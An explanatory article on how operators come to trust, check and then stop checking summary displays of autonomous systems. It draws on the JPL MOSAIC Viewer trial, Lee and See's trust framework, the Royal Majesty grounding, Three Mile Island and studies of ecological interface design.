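# Trust in summary displays of autonomous systems: why users check the underlying details and then stop

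## What are summary displays, and what does it mean to trust one well?

A summary display condenses many data points about an automated system into a few marks, numbers or sentences. People who supervise robots, automated plants or software agents usually work from one, and can open the underlying data (the readings, records or logs it summarizes) with a click or two. Researchers who study trust in summary displays ask when people check those data, why they stop, and what happens if the summary turns out to be wrong.

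*A Visual Analytics Approach to Debugging Cooperative, Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems' Worldviews* (Bae, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool called MOSAIC Viewer. Suppose an operator at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) uses it to check on nine simulated robots and a base station. Each machine keeps a "worldview", a stored record of its own state and its latest estimates of the others' states, and uses it to compute which machine should do which task. The machines' plans are compatible as long as all ten records match. If a weak radio link causes the records to differ, two robots may do the same task, or none may do it. The operator sees no warning in the overview and no differences in the comparison panel, and concludes that all the robots agree. The operator can see the matching values themselves with one click.

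The software makes 270 comparisons to produce that blank panel, 90 for each of three attributes. For each attribute, such as battery level, it fills a ten-by-ten grid in which the cell x<sub>ij</sub> holds machine i's value for machine j. It treats x<sub>jj</sub>, machine j's value for itself, as the reference, and draws x<sub>ij</sub> only where the two differ. Before they had the tool, JPL roboticists made such comparisons by eye. Bae and colleagues report that three of them needed 15 terminal windows, spread over two large screens, to debug three robots; one described how colleagues would "shout out the state" each was reading.

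### Supervisory control and the limits of attention

The operator's job is supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society divides the work into six functions: planning, programming the automation, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. A summary helps most with monitoring, but people tend to go back to the underlying readings to diagnose a problem.

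Researchers call the number of robots that one person can supervise at a required level of performance the fan-out. The classic estimate, which *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* discusses, needs only two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below some threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring that performance back up. While one robot runs unattended the operator has time to serve NT/IT others, which gives

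FO = NT/IT + 1.

With a neglect time of 50 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds, one person can operate six robots. With a seventh, at least one robot would always be below the threshold.

The estimate assumes identical robots that work independently, but the JPL machines take over one another's tasks, so the operator has to follow pairs of machines as well as single ones. Ten machines require 90 comparisons per attribute, and a hundred would require 9,900. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues offer a model that predicts fan-out more accurately than the usual ones based on neglect time, but nobody has found a universal number. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues explain in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) that the limit varies widely with the task, the controls and the behaviour of the swarm.

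Their own experiment suggests that it also varies with recent changes in the swarm's size. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones flying together, removed one drone partway through, and asked which colour had vanished. People answered less accurately when the swarm had just grown by eight drones than when its size had stayed the same, and more accurately when it had just shrunk by eight. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often flag a lost drone by itself, so the task measures how well people keep track of many moving things and provides little evidence about real fault detection.

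One person can supervise a hundred robots if they don't try to follow each one. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied field exercises that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran at Army urban training sites. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compares the swarm commander to a quarterback, who picks a play for the whole team and makes small adjustments to it. According to Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the commanders' estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed their missions.

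### Displays of each unit and displays of the whole

Designers can therefore show each robot individually or the group as a whole. Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) call these micro-level and macro-level transparency in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*. A micro-level display shows each drone's state and intentions. A macro-level display aggregates them, for instance into a heatmap of the ground the swarm has covered.

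In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) compared a display that drew every individual aircraft with one that represented each collective of aircraft abstractly. Operators assisted four collectives of 200 simulated aircraft each, helping each collective pick the best available site within 500 metres, move there, and then pick again. With the abstract display, the human-collective teams performed better, and the gap between operators of differing ability was smaller.

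That task was about a property of the group, which site the collective was coming to favour, so a picture of the group suited it. Roundtree and colleagues found conflicting results in earlier work, where abstract displays had done worse when operators had to send a swarm towards some places and keep it away from others. The type of question seems to matter as much as the number of robots. In a previous study by Abioye's group, people preferred heatmaps for large swarms and urgent tasks, and displays of individual drones for troubleshooting and finding errors. This makes summaries hard to design, because when something has gone wrong, people want the detail that the summary leaves out. Designers usually compromise by keeping the readings one click away, which helps only if users open them.

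### Trust, reliance and verification

Clicking through to the readings is a form of verification, or checking, which means comparing what a summary or an automated aid reports with other evidence before relying on it. Reliance means acting on the report or letting the system act. Trust differs from both. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that is still the source of much of the field's vocabulary, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something.

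Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain that they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, perceived risk and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect the intention, and a lack of time can prevent the behaviour.

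Trust, reliance and verification therefore do not always go together. Lee and See's example of trust without reliance is an operator who trusts an automatic controller and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on. An operator who doubts the "all in agreement" display but must send a command within ten seconds will rely on it anyway. A person can also verify without distrusting the display, because a procedure requires it or because a newcomer wants to learn what the marks on the screen mean. A count of clicks therefore does not measure trust, though a change in the count may be a clue to it.

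### What trust rests on

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the current use is one they intended.

For the JPL display, performance information would be a record of how often the readings matched when the panel was blank. Process information would include the rule for comparing values and the fact that the panel covers three of the six attributes in each machine's worldview. Purpose information would be that Bae and colleagues built the tool to help people debug robots' schedules, which gives an operator little reason to consult it about a problem such as a worn wheel.

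People do not learn about a system's performance, process and purpose in a fixed order. New users have not seen how well the system performs, but they may have read what it is for, so their trust can begin with purpose and draw on the other two later. People also infer one from another, for example by guessing how a system works from its good performance. Trust based on several kinds of information tends to be sturdier than trust based on only one, which can collapse quickly.

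Since operators rarely observe the automation directly, they get most of this information through a display, and the display's appearance also influences them. Lee and See cite research in which pilots followed an aid's advice more blindly when the aid included detailed pictures. Abioye and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 120 people to identify casualties in blurry drone images and let one group request sharper ones. That group reported more trust in the drone swarm and a heavier workload, but did not correctly identify significantly more casualties.

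### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust, and they give three ways to judge it.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Suppose an aid issues 1,000 reports and 950 are right. An operator who assumes the aid is always right will act on all 50 wrong reports. One who expects half the reports to be wrong may recheck all 1,000, and 950 of those rechecks will only confirm the report. Calibrated trust here means expecting about one error in 20 reports. How often to check also depends on the consequences of an error, since one that loses a robot deserves more care than one that wastes a minute.

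Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If one display is right 95% of the time and another 65%, an operator who trusts each at 80% has the right level of trust on average, but trusts the first too little and the second too much.

Specificity concerns which part of the system a person trusts, and when. Bae and colleagues describe a case in which the display correctly showed that the worldviews agreed, although only one of the four robots eligible for science work had finished it. An operator with high functional specificity would trust the report of agreement without taking it as evidence that the science work was going well.

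Temporal specificity is the same idea applied to changing conditions. Say a display is right 99% of the time on open ground, where the robots spend five hours in every six, and 75% of the time behind a hill that blocks their radios, so that it is right 95% of the time overall. A user who always trusts it at 95% looks perfectly calibrated over the whole day but trusts it far too much during the hour behind the hill.

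Trust changes with conditions, but it lags behind them. In experiments by Lee and Neville Moray, on which the review draws, trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually after the repair. This pattern fit a first-order differential equation, the simplest of which is dT/dt = (C − T)/τ, where T is trust, C is the level that current performance would justify, and τ is a time constant. If τ is 20 minutes, trust closes about 63% of the gap between T and C in the first 20 minutes, so a robot that passes behind a hill for ten minutes will reappear before the operator's trust has caught up. Lee and Moray's time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automation.

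### Over-trust, complacency and automation bias

Over-trust is more trust than the system's dependability warrants, and under-trust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is less. They illustrate over-trust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of under-trust is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

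Both terms describe attitudes, but complacency, as used here, is a behaviour. A person is complacent when they check an automated system less than its dependability and the stakes warrant. Someone who seldom checks a very dependable display is therefore not complacent if its mistakes would do little harm. Automation bias is a tendency to give an automated aid's output more weight than it deserves against other evidence, or to use it instead of looking at other evidence. It can produce a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation from the aid, or an omission error, in which a person fails to act because the aid raised no alarm.

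Complacency and automation bias overlap when someone accepts an output without looking further. If the JPL panel stayed blank while the robots' records differed, that would be a silent error, which triggers no warning and is found only if someone looks. An operator who should have opened the readings but did not would be complacent and would also have committed an omission error. Complacency and automation bias can also occur separately. A person who opens the readings, sees that they contradict the aid, and sides with the aid anyway shows automation bias despite having checked. Someone who skips a check that the stakes called for is complacent even if the summary happens to be right and there is no error to notice.

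This makes complacency hard to identify from behaviour alone. The operators who tried MOSAIC Viewer at JPL opened the details at first but had largely stopped by the third task, which fits complacency and well-calibrated trust equally well. To tell which it was, an observer would need to know how often the summary was wrong and how serious the consequences of a missed error would have been.

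## What did operators do in the study where checking stopped?

Bae and colleagues worked with roboticists at JPL for a year and presented the results at the IEEE visualization conference in October 2020. They first studied how the roboticists debugged their machines, then built MOSAIC Viewer and watched 12 roboticists use it. The figures on checking come from that trial. Interpreting the figures requires knowing how the robots' records come to differ and how the software compares them.

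### How the robots' worldviews fall out of step

MOSAIC is JPL's framework for sharing computing work among robots. A small rover with a slow processor can pass a job such as path planning to a neighbour or a base station and use the time saved for science. *Multi-Robot On-site Shared Analytics Information and Computing* (Vander Hook, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) reports an outdoor test in which people carried small computers in place of rovers. When neighbours shared the work, some computers could schedule three times as many sampling tasks as they could alone.

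No robot is in charge of the others. The robots repeat a three-phase cycle, which took 45 seconds in the field test. For the first five seconds, they broadcast their own state and pass on what they receive until every robot has the same information. For the next ten seconds, each robot computes a schedule for the whole team. The scheduling software is deterministic, so robots with the same information compute the same schedule without negotiating. In the remaining 30 seconds, each robot carries out the tasks that its own copy of the schedule assigns to it.

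Vander Hook and colleagues acknowledge that their scheduling approach is not robust to a failure at the broadcast stage, and robots on rough ground often lose radio contact. In a closely related JPL system, described in *The Pluggable Distributed Resource Allocator (PDRA)* (Rossi, Vaquero and colleagues, 2020), each robot reports the bandwidth of its radio links, its battery level, and whether it is in an area worth sampling. A robot that misses a report plans with the old value.

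A scheduling rule much simpler than JPL's shows the consequences. Suppose the robot with the fullest battery takes the next job. Robot 1 has 55% of its charge left and robot 2 has 50%, so robot 1 should take it. But robot 1 missed robot 2's latest report and still has the previous value, 60%. So robot 1 assigns the job to robot 2, robot 2 assigns it to robot 1, and neither does it. If robot 2 had instead recharged to 60% while robot 1 still had an old value of 45%, each robot would assign the job to itself and both would do it.

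The software that Rossi and colleagues built limits the damage. When a robot receives a job that its own schedule assigns to another machine, it forwards the job there. In the first case above, robots 1 and 2 could keep forwarding a job to each other, so the software discards any job that has circulated for too long. Each robot also checks the assignment again just before it starts a task, which lets the team recover from brief disagreements. These measures keep the robots working, but they don't alert an operator to the disagreement. Rossi and colleagues listed tools for identifying disagreements as future work. That same year, Bae's group, which included two of the same researchers, presented one.

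Without such a tool, the disagreements are hard to find. Each robot's schedule is correct given that robot's worldview, so someone who reads a single log may see nothing wrong. The fault only becomes visible when they compare logs, which is why the JPL roboticists needed so many terminal windows. They were using five per robot. At that rate, nine robots and a base station would need 50, and with a 45-second cycle the values could change before anyone finished comparing them.

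JPL has since tried a design in which the robots do not each have to work out the same plan. *Multi-Robot Cooperative Autonomy on the Moon* (Rabideau, Russino and colleagues, 2025) describes the CADRE mission, in which three rovers and a base station elect a leader that plans for the whole team. The mission had not yet flown when Kanjumba wrote about it in September 2026 in *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves*.

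### How the software compares worldviews

The grid that MOSAIC Viewer builds for each attribute is easiest to follow with only three robots. Here it is for battery level, in per cent, with the two robots from the example above and a third:

| Worldview held by | Robot 1's battery | Robot 2's battery | Robot 3's battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | **55** | 60 | 40 |
| Robot 2 | 55 | **50** | 40 |
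| Robot 3 | 65 | 60 | **40** |

Each robot's value for itself, shown in bold on the diagonal, is the reference. The software compares the other values in each column with the bold one. In the first column, robot 2's value matches the reference of 55, but robot 3's value is 65. In the second column, robots 1 and 3 both have 60, but the reference is 50. All the values in the third column match. Three of the six comparisons are mismatches.

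The software then hides the matches, and two counts for each robot summarize the grid. One runs along the row and gives the number of other robots about which this robot holds a wrong value. The other runs down the column and gives the number of other robots that hold a wrong value about this one. In symbols, with x<sub>ij</sub> as robot i's value for robot j,

row count of robot i = the number of robots j for which x<sub>ij</sub> ≠ x<sub>jj</sub>

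column count of robot j = the number of robots i for which x<sub>ij</sub> ≠ x<sub>jj</sub>.

For the three robots, this leaves:

| Worldview held by | Robot 1's battery | Robot 2's battery | Robot 3's battery | Row count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | | 60 | | 1 |
| Robot 2 | | | | 0 |
| Robot 3 | 65 | 60 | | 2 |
| **Column count** | 1 | 2 | 0 | |

The two counts help an operator find the cause. A high row count suggests that a robot is not receiving reports, and a high column count suggests that its own reports are not reaching its teammates. Here robot 2 has a row count of 0 and a column count of 2. It is up to date on its teammates, but they are out of date on it, so an operator might suspect its transmitter.

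A broken transmitter on robot 2 could explain all three mismatches. If a hill stands between robots 1 and 3, they can only reach each other through robot 2. Once robot 2 stops transmitting, robot 1 no longer receives robot 2's reports, and robot 3 receives nothing from either of the others. Robot 2 still receives reports from both, so its row has no mismatches.

In this story robot 1 has also lost contact with robot 3, but that cell in the grid is blank. Robot 3's battery has stayed at 40% since its last report got through, so robot 1's old value happens to be right. A blank cell means only that two stored values match, so the radio link between the two robots may still be down.

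Operators can show the hidden values with a toggle. In the example, the toggle would show that robot 2 holds 55 for robot 1, the same value that robot 1 holds for itself. Operators can use this to check whether the panel compared the stored records correctly, but not to detect a faulty battery gauge, because every robot would have received the same wrong reading.

For the ten machines in MOSAIC Viewer's scenarios, 20 counts per attribute replace 90 comparisons. The reduction is greatest when all is well, because the panel is then blank. But the panel would also be blank if the comparison had failed to register any differences, so a careful user has reason to press the toggle.

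### The trial with 12 roboticists

The 12 participants all worked in robotics at JPL. After one training scenario, each used MOSAIC Viewer in three test scenarios to work out what the robots were doing and whether the robots' worldviews agreed. Bae and colleagues counted participants' clicks and asked them to think aloud as they worked, saying what they were looking at and why. These comments matter because a click count doesn't show whether someone pressed the toggle to test the panel, to look up a battery level, or just to find out what the button does.

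Bae and colleagues counterbalanced the three test scenarios, so different participants saw them in different orders. If everyone had finished with the same scenario, checking might have dropped at the end only because that scenario was easy or gave people less to check. Counterbalancing makes this explanation much less likely, but it cannot separate the effects of practice from those of tiredness or wanting to finish, because these all build up over a session whatever the order of the scenarios.

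Nobody in the trial worked through the same scenarios with another interface, such as terminal windows or a version of MOSAIC Viewer that displayed every value from the start. Bae and colleagues report that the tool was faster and easier to use than the roboticists' existing methods. This finding relies on participants' experience of those methods, not a timed comparison, though they were well placed to judge because debugging robots was part of their work. We can't tell from the trial whether people check less with a summary than with another display.

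### How quickly the checking stopped

In the first test scenario, 8 of the 12 participants used the toggle to validate the display. Three did so in the second scenario, and none did in the third.

The 12 participants could each have used the toggle to validate the panel in three scenarios, or 36 times in all, and they did so 11 times. Four people did not do this even in the first scenario, when they had only just learned to use the tool. The other eight did, which leaves three checks in the later scenarios, so at least five of the eight stopped checking after the first.

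Participants could also check using the tool's task highlighting. The number who did so fell from seven to three, but this decline was slower, and some were still checking this way after everyone had stopped using the toggle. Highlighting a task also helps a person follow the schedule, so participants may have kept using it as part of the job. The toggle mostly brings back values that the software has already found to match, which is of little use to someone who accepts the comparison.

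The drop in toggle use is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the sample was only twelve people. All eight people who used the toggle as a check in the first scenario had stopped by the third, and nobody had started. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all eight would have gone in the same direction only one time in 128. The evidence on highlighting is weaker. The net fall of four could mean that four people stopped and nobody started, and four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

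Some JPL roboticists might still check by the third scenario, even though none of the 12 in the trial did. If one in five would, a group of 12 would include no checkers about 7% of the time. The trial is good evidence that this kind of checking fell steeply, but much weaker evidence of how low it would settle in a larger group.

### Participants who misread the display

Three participants, P4, P7 and P9, misread the display even though they had completed the training and could open the details at any time.

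These mistakes are a separate problem from the decline in checking. The toggle guards against faults in the software's comparison, but in these cases the display was correct and the person drew the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who thinks they have understood a display has little reason to doubt their reading and look further, which they would need to do to catch the mistake.

Opening the details may not help much even then. Suppose an operator mixes up the rows and columns of the battery grid. They would see the two marks in robot 2's column and conclude that robot 2 has missed reports from both teammates, when both teammates have missed reports from robot 2. They would then inspect its receiver instead of its transmitter. If they pressed the toggle, they would see more numbers in the same arrangement and could misread those too. They would notice the mistake only if they compared the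 grid with something outside it, such as robot 2's own log.

Three of the 12 people in the trial misread a panel, which gives only a rough idea of how common misreadings are. The trial does show that specialists can misread a tool soon after training, even when researchers designed it around the needs of JPL's own roboticists. A study that counted only clicks would have missed these errors, since people may click in the same places whether or not they read a panel correctly.

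### Whether the falling counts measure trust

Bae and colleagues inferred from participants' clicks and comments that they had come to trust the display. This is a sensible reading, since people tested the panel, found that it was right and stopped testing it. The comments add the participants' own account of what they were doing. But the study did not measure trust separately, and checking can fall for other reasons.

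*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of 30 ways to measure trust, lists verification among the behavioural measures and treats it as a sign of distrust. But checking also takes time and effort, so people may skip it when they are busy, and there is some evidence that they check more when they have too little to do. People also rely more on themselves when they think the stakes are high.

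The robots in the JPL study were simulated, so a participant who overlooked a disagreement would not have lost a rover or a day of science. The review calls trust "effectively meaningless" when nothing can go wrong. Some participants may have stopped checking because a mistake would have had no consequences, and they might press the toggle every time before sending a command to a real machine. Participants may also have trusted the tool more than outsiders would, since some of the people who worked on it were their colleagues at JPL.

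Some of the early clicks may also have come from newcomers learning what a blank cell means. They only need to learn this once, so use of the toggle would fall even if their trust in the panel never changed. Thinking aloud helps to distinguish clicks made to learn the display from clicks made to test it, though a single click can easily serve both purposes.

A questionnaire after each scenario would have helped but not settled the matter. In *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?*, Elhamdadi, Gaba and colleagues (2022) found that researchers who study data displays had no agreed definition of trust or way to measure it. They describe an experiment in which people rated how far they trusted several maps and also chose one for a fire engine to follow in an imaginary emergency. People did not always choose the maps with high ratings. They also discuss a 12-question scale for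 trust in automation that had appeared in 179 papers by 2019. People who answered its positive questions first gave significantly higher trust scores than people who answered the negative questions first or all the questions in random order.

The most important limit is that Bae and colleagues never made the summary panel fail. The panel was right whenever participants checked it, so the trial could not show whether their checks would have caught an error, whether those who had stopped checking would have noticed one, or whether they were right to stop.

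The researchers could have addressed some of this with one more scenario, in which the panel stayed blank while the robots' records differed, and recorded who found the difference and how. If participants had behaved as they did in the third scenario, none would have found it with the toggle. A few might have found it through the task highlighting, for example by noticing a job that two robots had both scheduled.

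The session was also short. Three scenarios are enough to see checking decline, but an operator may use the same display for months, through software updates, crew changes and occasional faults. The trial provides no evidence on whether people start checking again after a long break or a first bad experience.

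## What does a check of the details establish?

If the panel had failed during the JPL trial, the toggle would have exposed some kinds of failure and left others hidden. An operator who sees a blank panel and concludes that all is well depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Are the underlying data true?
2. Does the summary follow from the data?
3. Has the operator read the summary correctly?
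4. Is the system doing its job well?

Pressing the toggle tests whether the summary follows from the data and, in part, whether the operator has read the summary correctly. For example, an operator who took a blank cell to mean "no report received" would find a number there and realize the mistake.

The toggle can't show whether the stored values are true. It also can't show how well the robots are working, because ten robots with identical worldviews may all be following a poor schedule. Bae and colleagues observed that JPL's roboticists first established whether the worldviews matched, and only then asked how many tasks the robots were completing and which robot was doing each one.

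### A wrong value that every robot shares

A small change to the three-robot battery example shows the toggle's limits. Suppose the radios now work, but robot 2's battery gauge has failed and reads 60% when only 20% is left. Robot 2 stores 60% as its own battery level and broadcasts it, and the other two robots store the value they receive.

| Worldview held by | Robot 1's battery | Robot 2's battery | Robot 3's battery |
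|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | **55** | 60 | 40 |
| Robot 2 | 55 | **60** | 40 |
| Robot 3 | 55 | 60 | **40** |
| *Actual charge* | *55* | *20* | *40* |

The software has no access to the bottom row. All six of its comparisons match, so the panel is blank, and the toggle shows three 60s in robot 2's column. The summary follows from the data, and an operator who takes it to mean that the robots agree has read it correctly. But if the next job goes to the robot with the fullest battery, all three robots will assign it to robot 2, which will set out with a third of the charge they have on record.

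The panel can mark a correct value as the error because its choice of reference relies on what Bae and colleagues call the "strong assumption" that a robot knows its own state best. Suppose robot 3 missed the faulty report and still holds an earlier, correct value of 20. The panel would display that 20 as a mismatch, and an operator might look for a fault in robot 3's receiver.

To find the bad gauge, the operator needs a check that would give a different result if the gauge were wrong, which requires evidence that didn't come from the gauge. A separate voltage sensor would provide that evidence, and an estimate based on how far robot 2 has driven since it last charged might too.

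Suppose the operator thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the gauge is wrong. The stored values will match either way, so the chance is still 1 in 100 after the operator has pressed the toggle, and after they have pressed it fifty times. Now suppose a voltage sensor always agrees with a good gauge and agrees with a bad one only one time in 20. If it agrees, the chance that the gauge is wrong falls to

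(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. One look at an independent source is worth more here than any number of looks at the stored values.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* made many checks in June 1995, but most of them relied on the same faulty source. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs the voyage.

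The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one by using the ship's heading and speed. It chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small characters, but it was in the chart room, behind the officers' main console, which went on displaying positions as before. Because dead reckoning made no allowance for wind and current, the ship drifted west of its route while the display showed it on course. It ran aground near Nantucket Island at 22:25 the next evening, about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. The error had gone unnoticed for about 33 hours, longer than the 24 that Lee and See give. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

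The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data. It compared its own dead-reckoning estimate with the position from the GPS receiver, and the alarm was supposed to sound if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the cable came loose, the receiver replaced its satellite position with an estimate from the same compass and speed log that the autopilot used, so the difference stayed near zero however far the ship drifted.

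The master also required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the console. When the master visited the bridge to check progress, he looked at both.

The ship's Loran-C receiver, which fixes a position from radio stations on land, was available as an independent check the whole time, and it gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. Near Bermuda, officers expected the two systems to agree to within a mile. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, it moved about half a mile off course every hour, so the gap between their positions would have looked abnormal by the first evening.

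It is less clear whether anyone made this comparison. The navigator testified that he often looked at the Loran-C position, and the chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found them about a mile apart. The chief officer's account is hard to reconcile with a working Loran-C, because the true gap should have been well over ten miles by then. The NTSB found no evidence that the Loran-C had malfunctioned and concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship grounded, said he regarded the Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to verify the GPS, a policy that works only if a GPS failure is obvious.

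The depth sounder was another independent source. Its alarm was normally set to go off when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but someone had left it at the harbour setting of zero. Had it been set to three metres, the alarm might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The crew did check the display against the outside world, but the check misled them. The chief officer was expecting to pass a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the right time and place. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from the expected one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, and he thought he didn't need to because the display showed the ship on course. He had used the displayed position to identify the buoy, so the buoy could not then confirm the position.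 Identifying it by its light would have been a real test, since the expected buoy had its own pattern of flashes.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The position data on the *Royal Majesty* were false. In the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979, the operators drew the wrong conclusion from an accurate indicator light.

A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The valve had also stuck open a year earlier, and the plant had responded by installing an indicator light in the control room. But the light showed only whether the control system had sent a signal to close the valve. The system sent the signal and the light changed, so the operators assumed the valve had closed, but it stayed open for more than two hours.

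If the operators could have clicked on the light to see the data behind it, they would have found a record of the command, with the correct time. The data were true and the summary followed from them. The operators' mistake was to think the light showed that the valve had closed, when it showed only that the command to close had been sent. More detail about the command would not have corrected this mistake, though a label that read "close signal sent" might have.

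The temperature in the pipe that carried away whatever escaped through the valve gave independent evidence of whether the valve was open. A reading of 200°F was supposed to indicate an open valve, and the temperature reached about 285°F. The operators looked at this temperature but thought it had a harmless explanation. The valve or one near it had been leaking for some time, so they were used to high readings. They also knew the valve had just opened and expected the pipe to take a while to cool. An independent check is only useful if its result would look different when something is wrong, and the old leak had made that difference harder to see.

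The operators could also have tested the valve by closing a second valve in the same line, which would have stopped the loss of water whatever the light showed. When someone finally closed the second valve, the pressure in the cooling system began to rise.

### Sensor faults in displays that calculate more

Some displays are designed to make bad data easier to notice. An ecological interface presents the relationships that govern a plant, such as balances of mass and energy, as well as individual readings. Suppose 5 litres of water a second flow into a tank and 3 flow out. The volume should then rise by 2 litres a second, and if it holds steady, either the tank is leaking or a sensor is wrong. The display can make this visible by drawing the imbalance

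r = inflow − outflow − rate of change of volume,

which should be zero.

This works if separate sensors measure all three quantities. If the plant has no outflow meter and the software calculates outflow as inflow minus the rate of change of volume, r is zero by definition, however badly the tank leaks. The display would look the same as before, but it would be comparing a number with itself, as the alarm on the *Royal Majesty* did.

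*Ecological Interface Design* (Bijsterbosch, 2015) describes a disagreement among researchers about how ecological interfaces would cope with faulty sensors. One side argues that because the display includes relationships that ought to hold, a bad reading should break one of them and stand out. The other side warns that a vivid picture of the plant may lead operators to confuse the displayed state with the real one. Some control engineers would rather leave fault detection to software that compares the plant with a mathematical model. Advocates of ecological interfaces reply that a model handles only the faults its designers foresaw.

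The experiments suggest that the choice of sensors matters at least as much as the style of display. Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, used a simulated pasteurization plant to compare an ecological display with a conventional diagram that gave readings as numbers. The ecological display seemed to help operators diagnose faults when dedicated sensors supplied its higher-level information. Diagnoses were less accurate when software derived that information from sensors elsewhere in the plant. Operators made the best diagnoses using the ecological display with a full set of instruments. With a minimal set, diagnoses worsened more for the ecological display than for the conventional diagram and ended up slightly worse, though this final difference was not statistically significant.

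In Reising's study, sensor failures did not harm operators' control of the plant during steady running, with either display. If operators can keep a plant steady while a sensor is wrong, their good performance is weak evidence that the sensors are right.

St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually increased the random noise in selected sensors of a simulated heating and water plant. At every noise level, people with an ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than people without one. But noise is a relatively visible fault because it makes the reading jump about. Robot 2's gauge gives a steady, plausible number, so these results may not apply to it.

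Bijsterbosch's own experiment in simulated air traffic control did use a steady error. Sixteen students and researchers at Delft University of Technology supervised software that suggested how to keep aircraft apart. The main screen showed aircraft positions from ground radar. A second diagram, which participants could open for any aircraft, marked the speeds and headings that would bring it too close to another. The software drew this diagram from positions the aircraft broadcast. In the scenarios with a fault, one aircraft broadcast a position wrong by 7.5 nautical miles, more than the 5-mile separation controllers had to maintain. The diagram then showed a safe gap where there was none, and three of the four suggestions in each scenario would have steered an aircraft into it. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject a suggestion before the software carried it out.

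One group had to work out which marked area belonged to which aircraft. For the other group, pointing at an aircraft highlighted its area, and clicking on an area highlighted the aircraft responsible. The group with highlighting detected the faults better and took longer to respond, which Bijsterbosch takes as a sign that they used the feature to check the suggestions. The benefit was clearest when traffic was complex.

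Highlighting worked as a test of the data because the aircraft symbol and the marked area came from different sources. If both had come from the broadcast, they would have lined up perfectly and both been wrong. Distance also limited the test, since the error barely changed the diagram beyond about 50 miles. Bijsterbosch had told participants always to check the suggestions against the radar picture, so the experiment shows how well people can detect a fault when they are looking for one. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, expect air traffic control to need human supervision for as long as the data are uncertain.

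### Fixed rules and changing inputs

How long a check stays informative depends on what produces the summary. MOSAIC Viewer compares values by a fixed rule, so a check will give the same result whenever it is repeated with the same values. An operator can therefore learn a lot from a few well-chosen checks. One matching pair and one mismatched pair would test the basic comparison. A grid in which robot 1 is wrong about robot 2, but robot 2 is right about robot 1, would show whether the software had swapped its rows and columns.

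The cases checked have to differ, because a fixed rule can be wrong about an unusual input. Suppose a programmer wrote the comparison so that two missing values count as a match. Checking fifty robots that are reporting normally would never reveal this error, but checking one that has just restarted might.

Past checks lose their value when the rule changes, as it may after a software update. Summaries written by AI agents are even harder to check this way, because no fixed rule connects an agent's action log to the sentences it writes.

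The inputs can also change while the rule stays the same. By June 1995 the *Royal Majesty*'s navigation system had been reliable for three and a half years, and the NTSB concluded that the officers may have thought this made a second source of position data unnecessary. But the system had been receiving satellite positions during those years. After the cable came loose, the console, map and software were the same but used a different kind of data, so the earlier reliability was no longer relevant.

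The officers had also learned from experience what a GPS fault looked like. Interference had sometimes disrupted the signal for a few minutes, making the ship's position jump about on the radar map and usually setting off the alarm. They could reasonably have inferred that a steady map and a silent alarm meant good data. This was true of the faults they had seen, but a complete loss of signal also left the map steady and the alarm silent.

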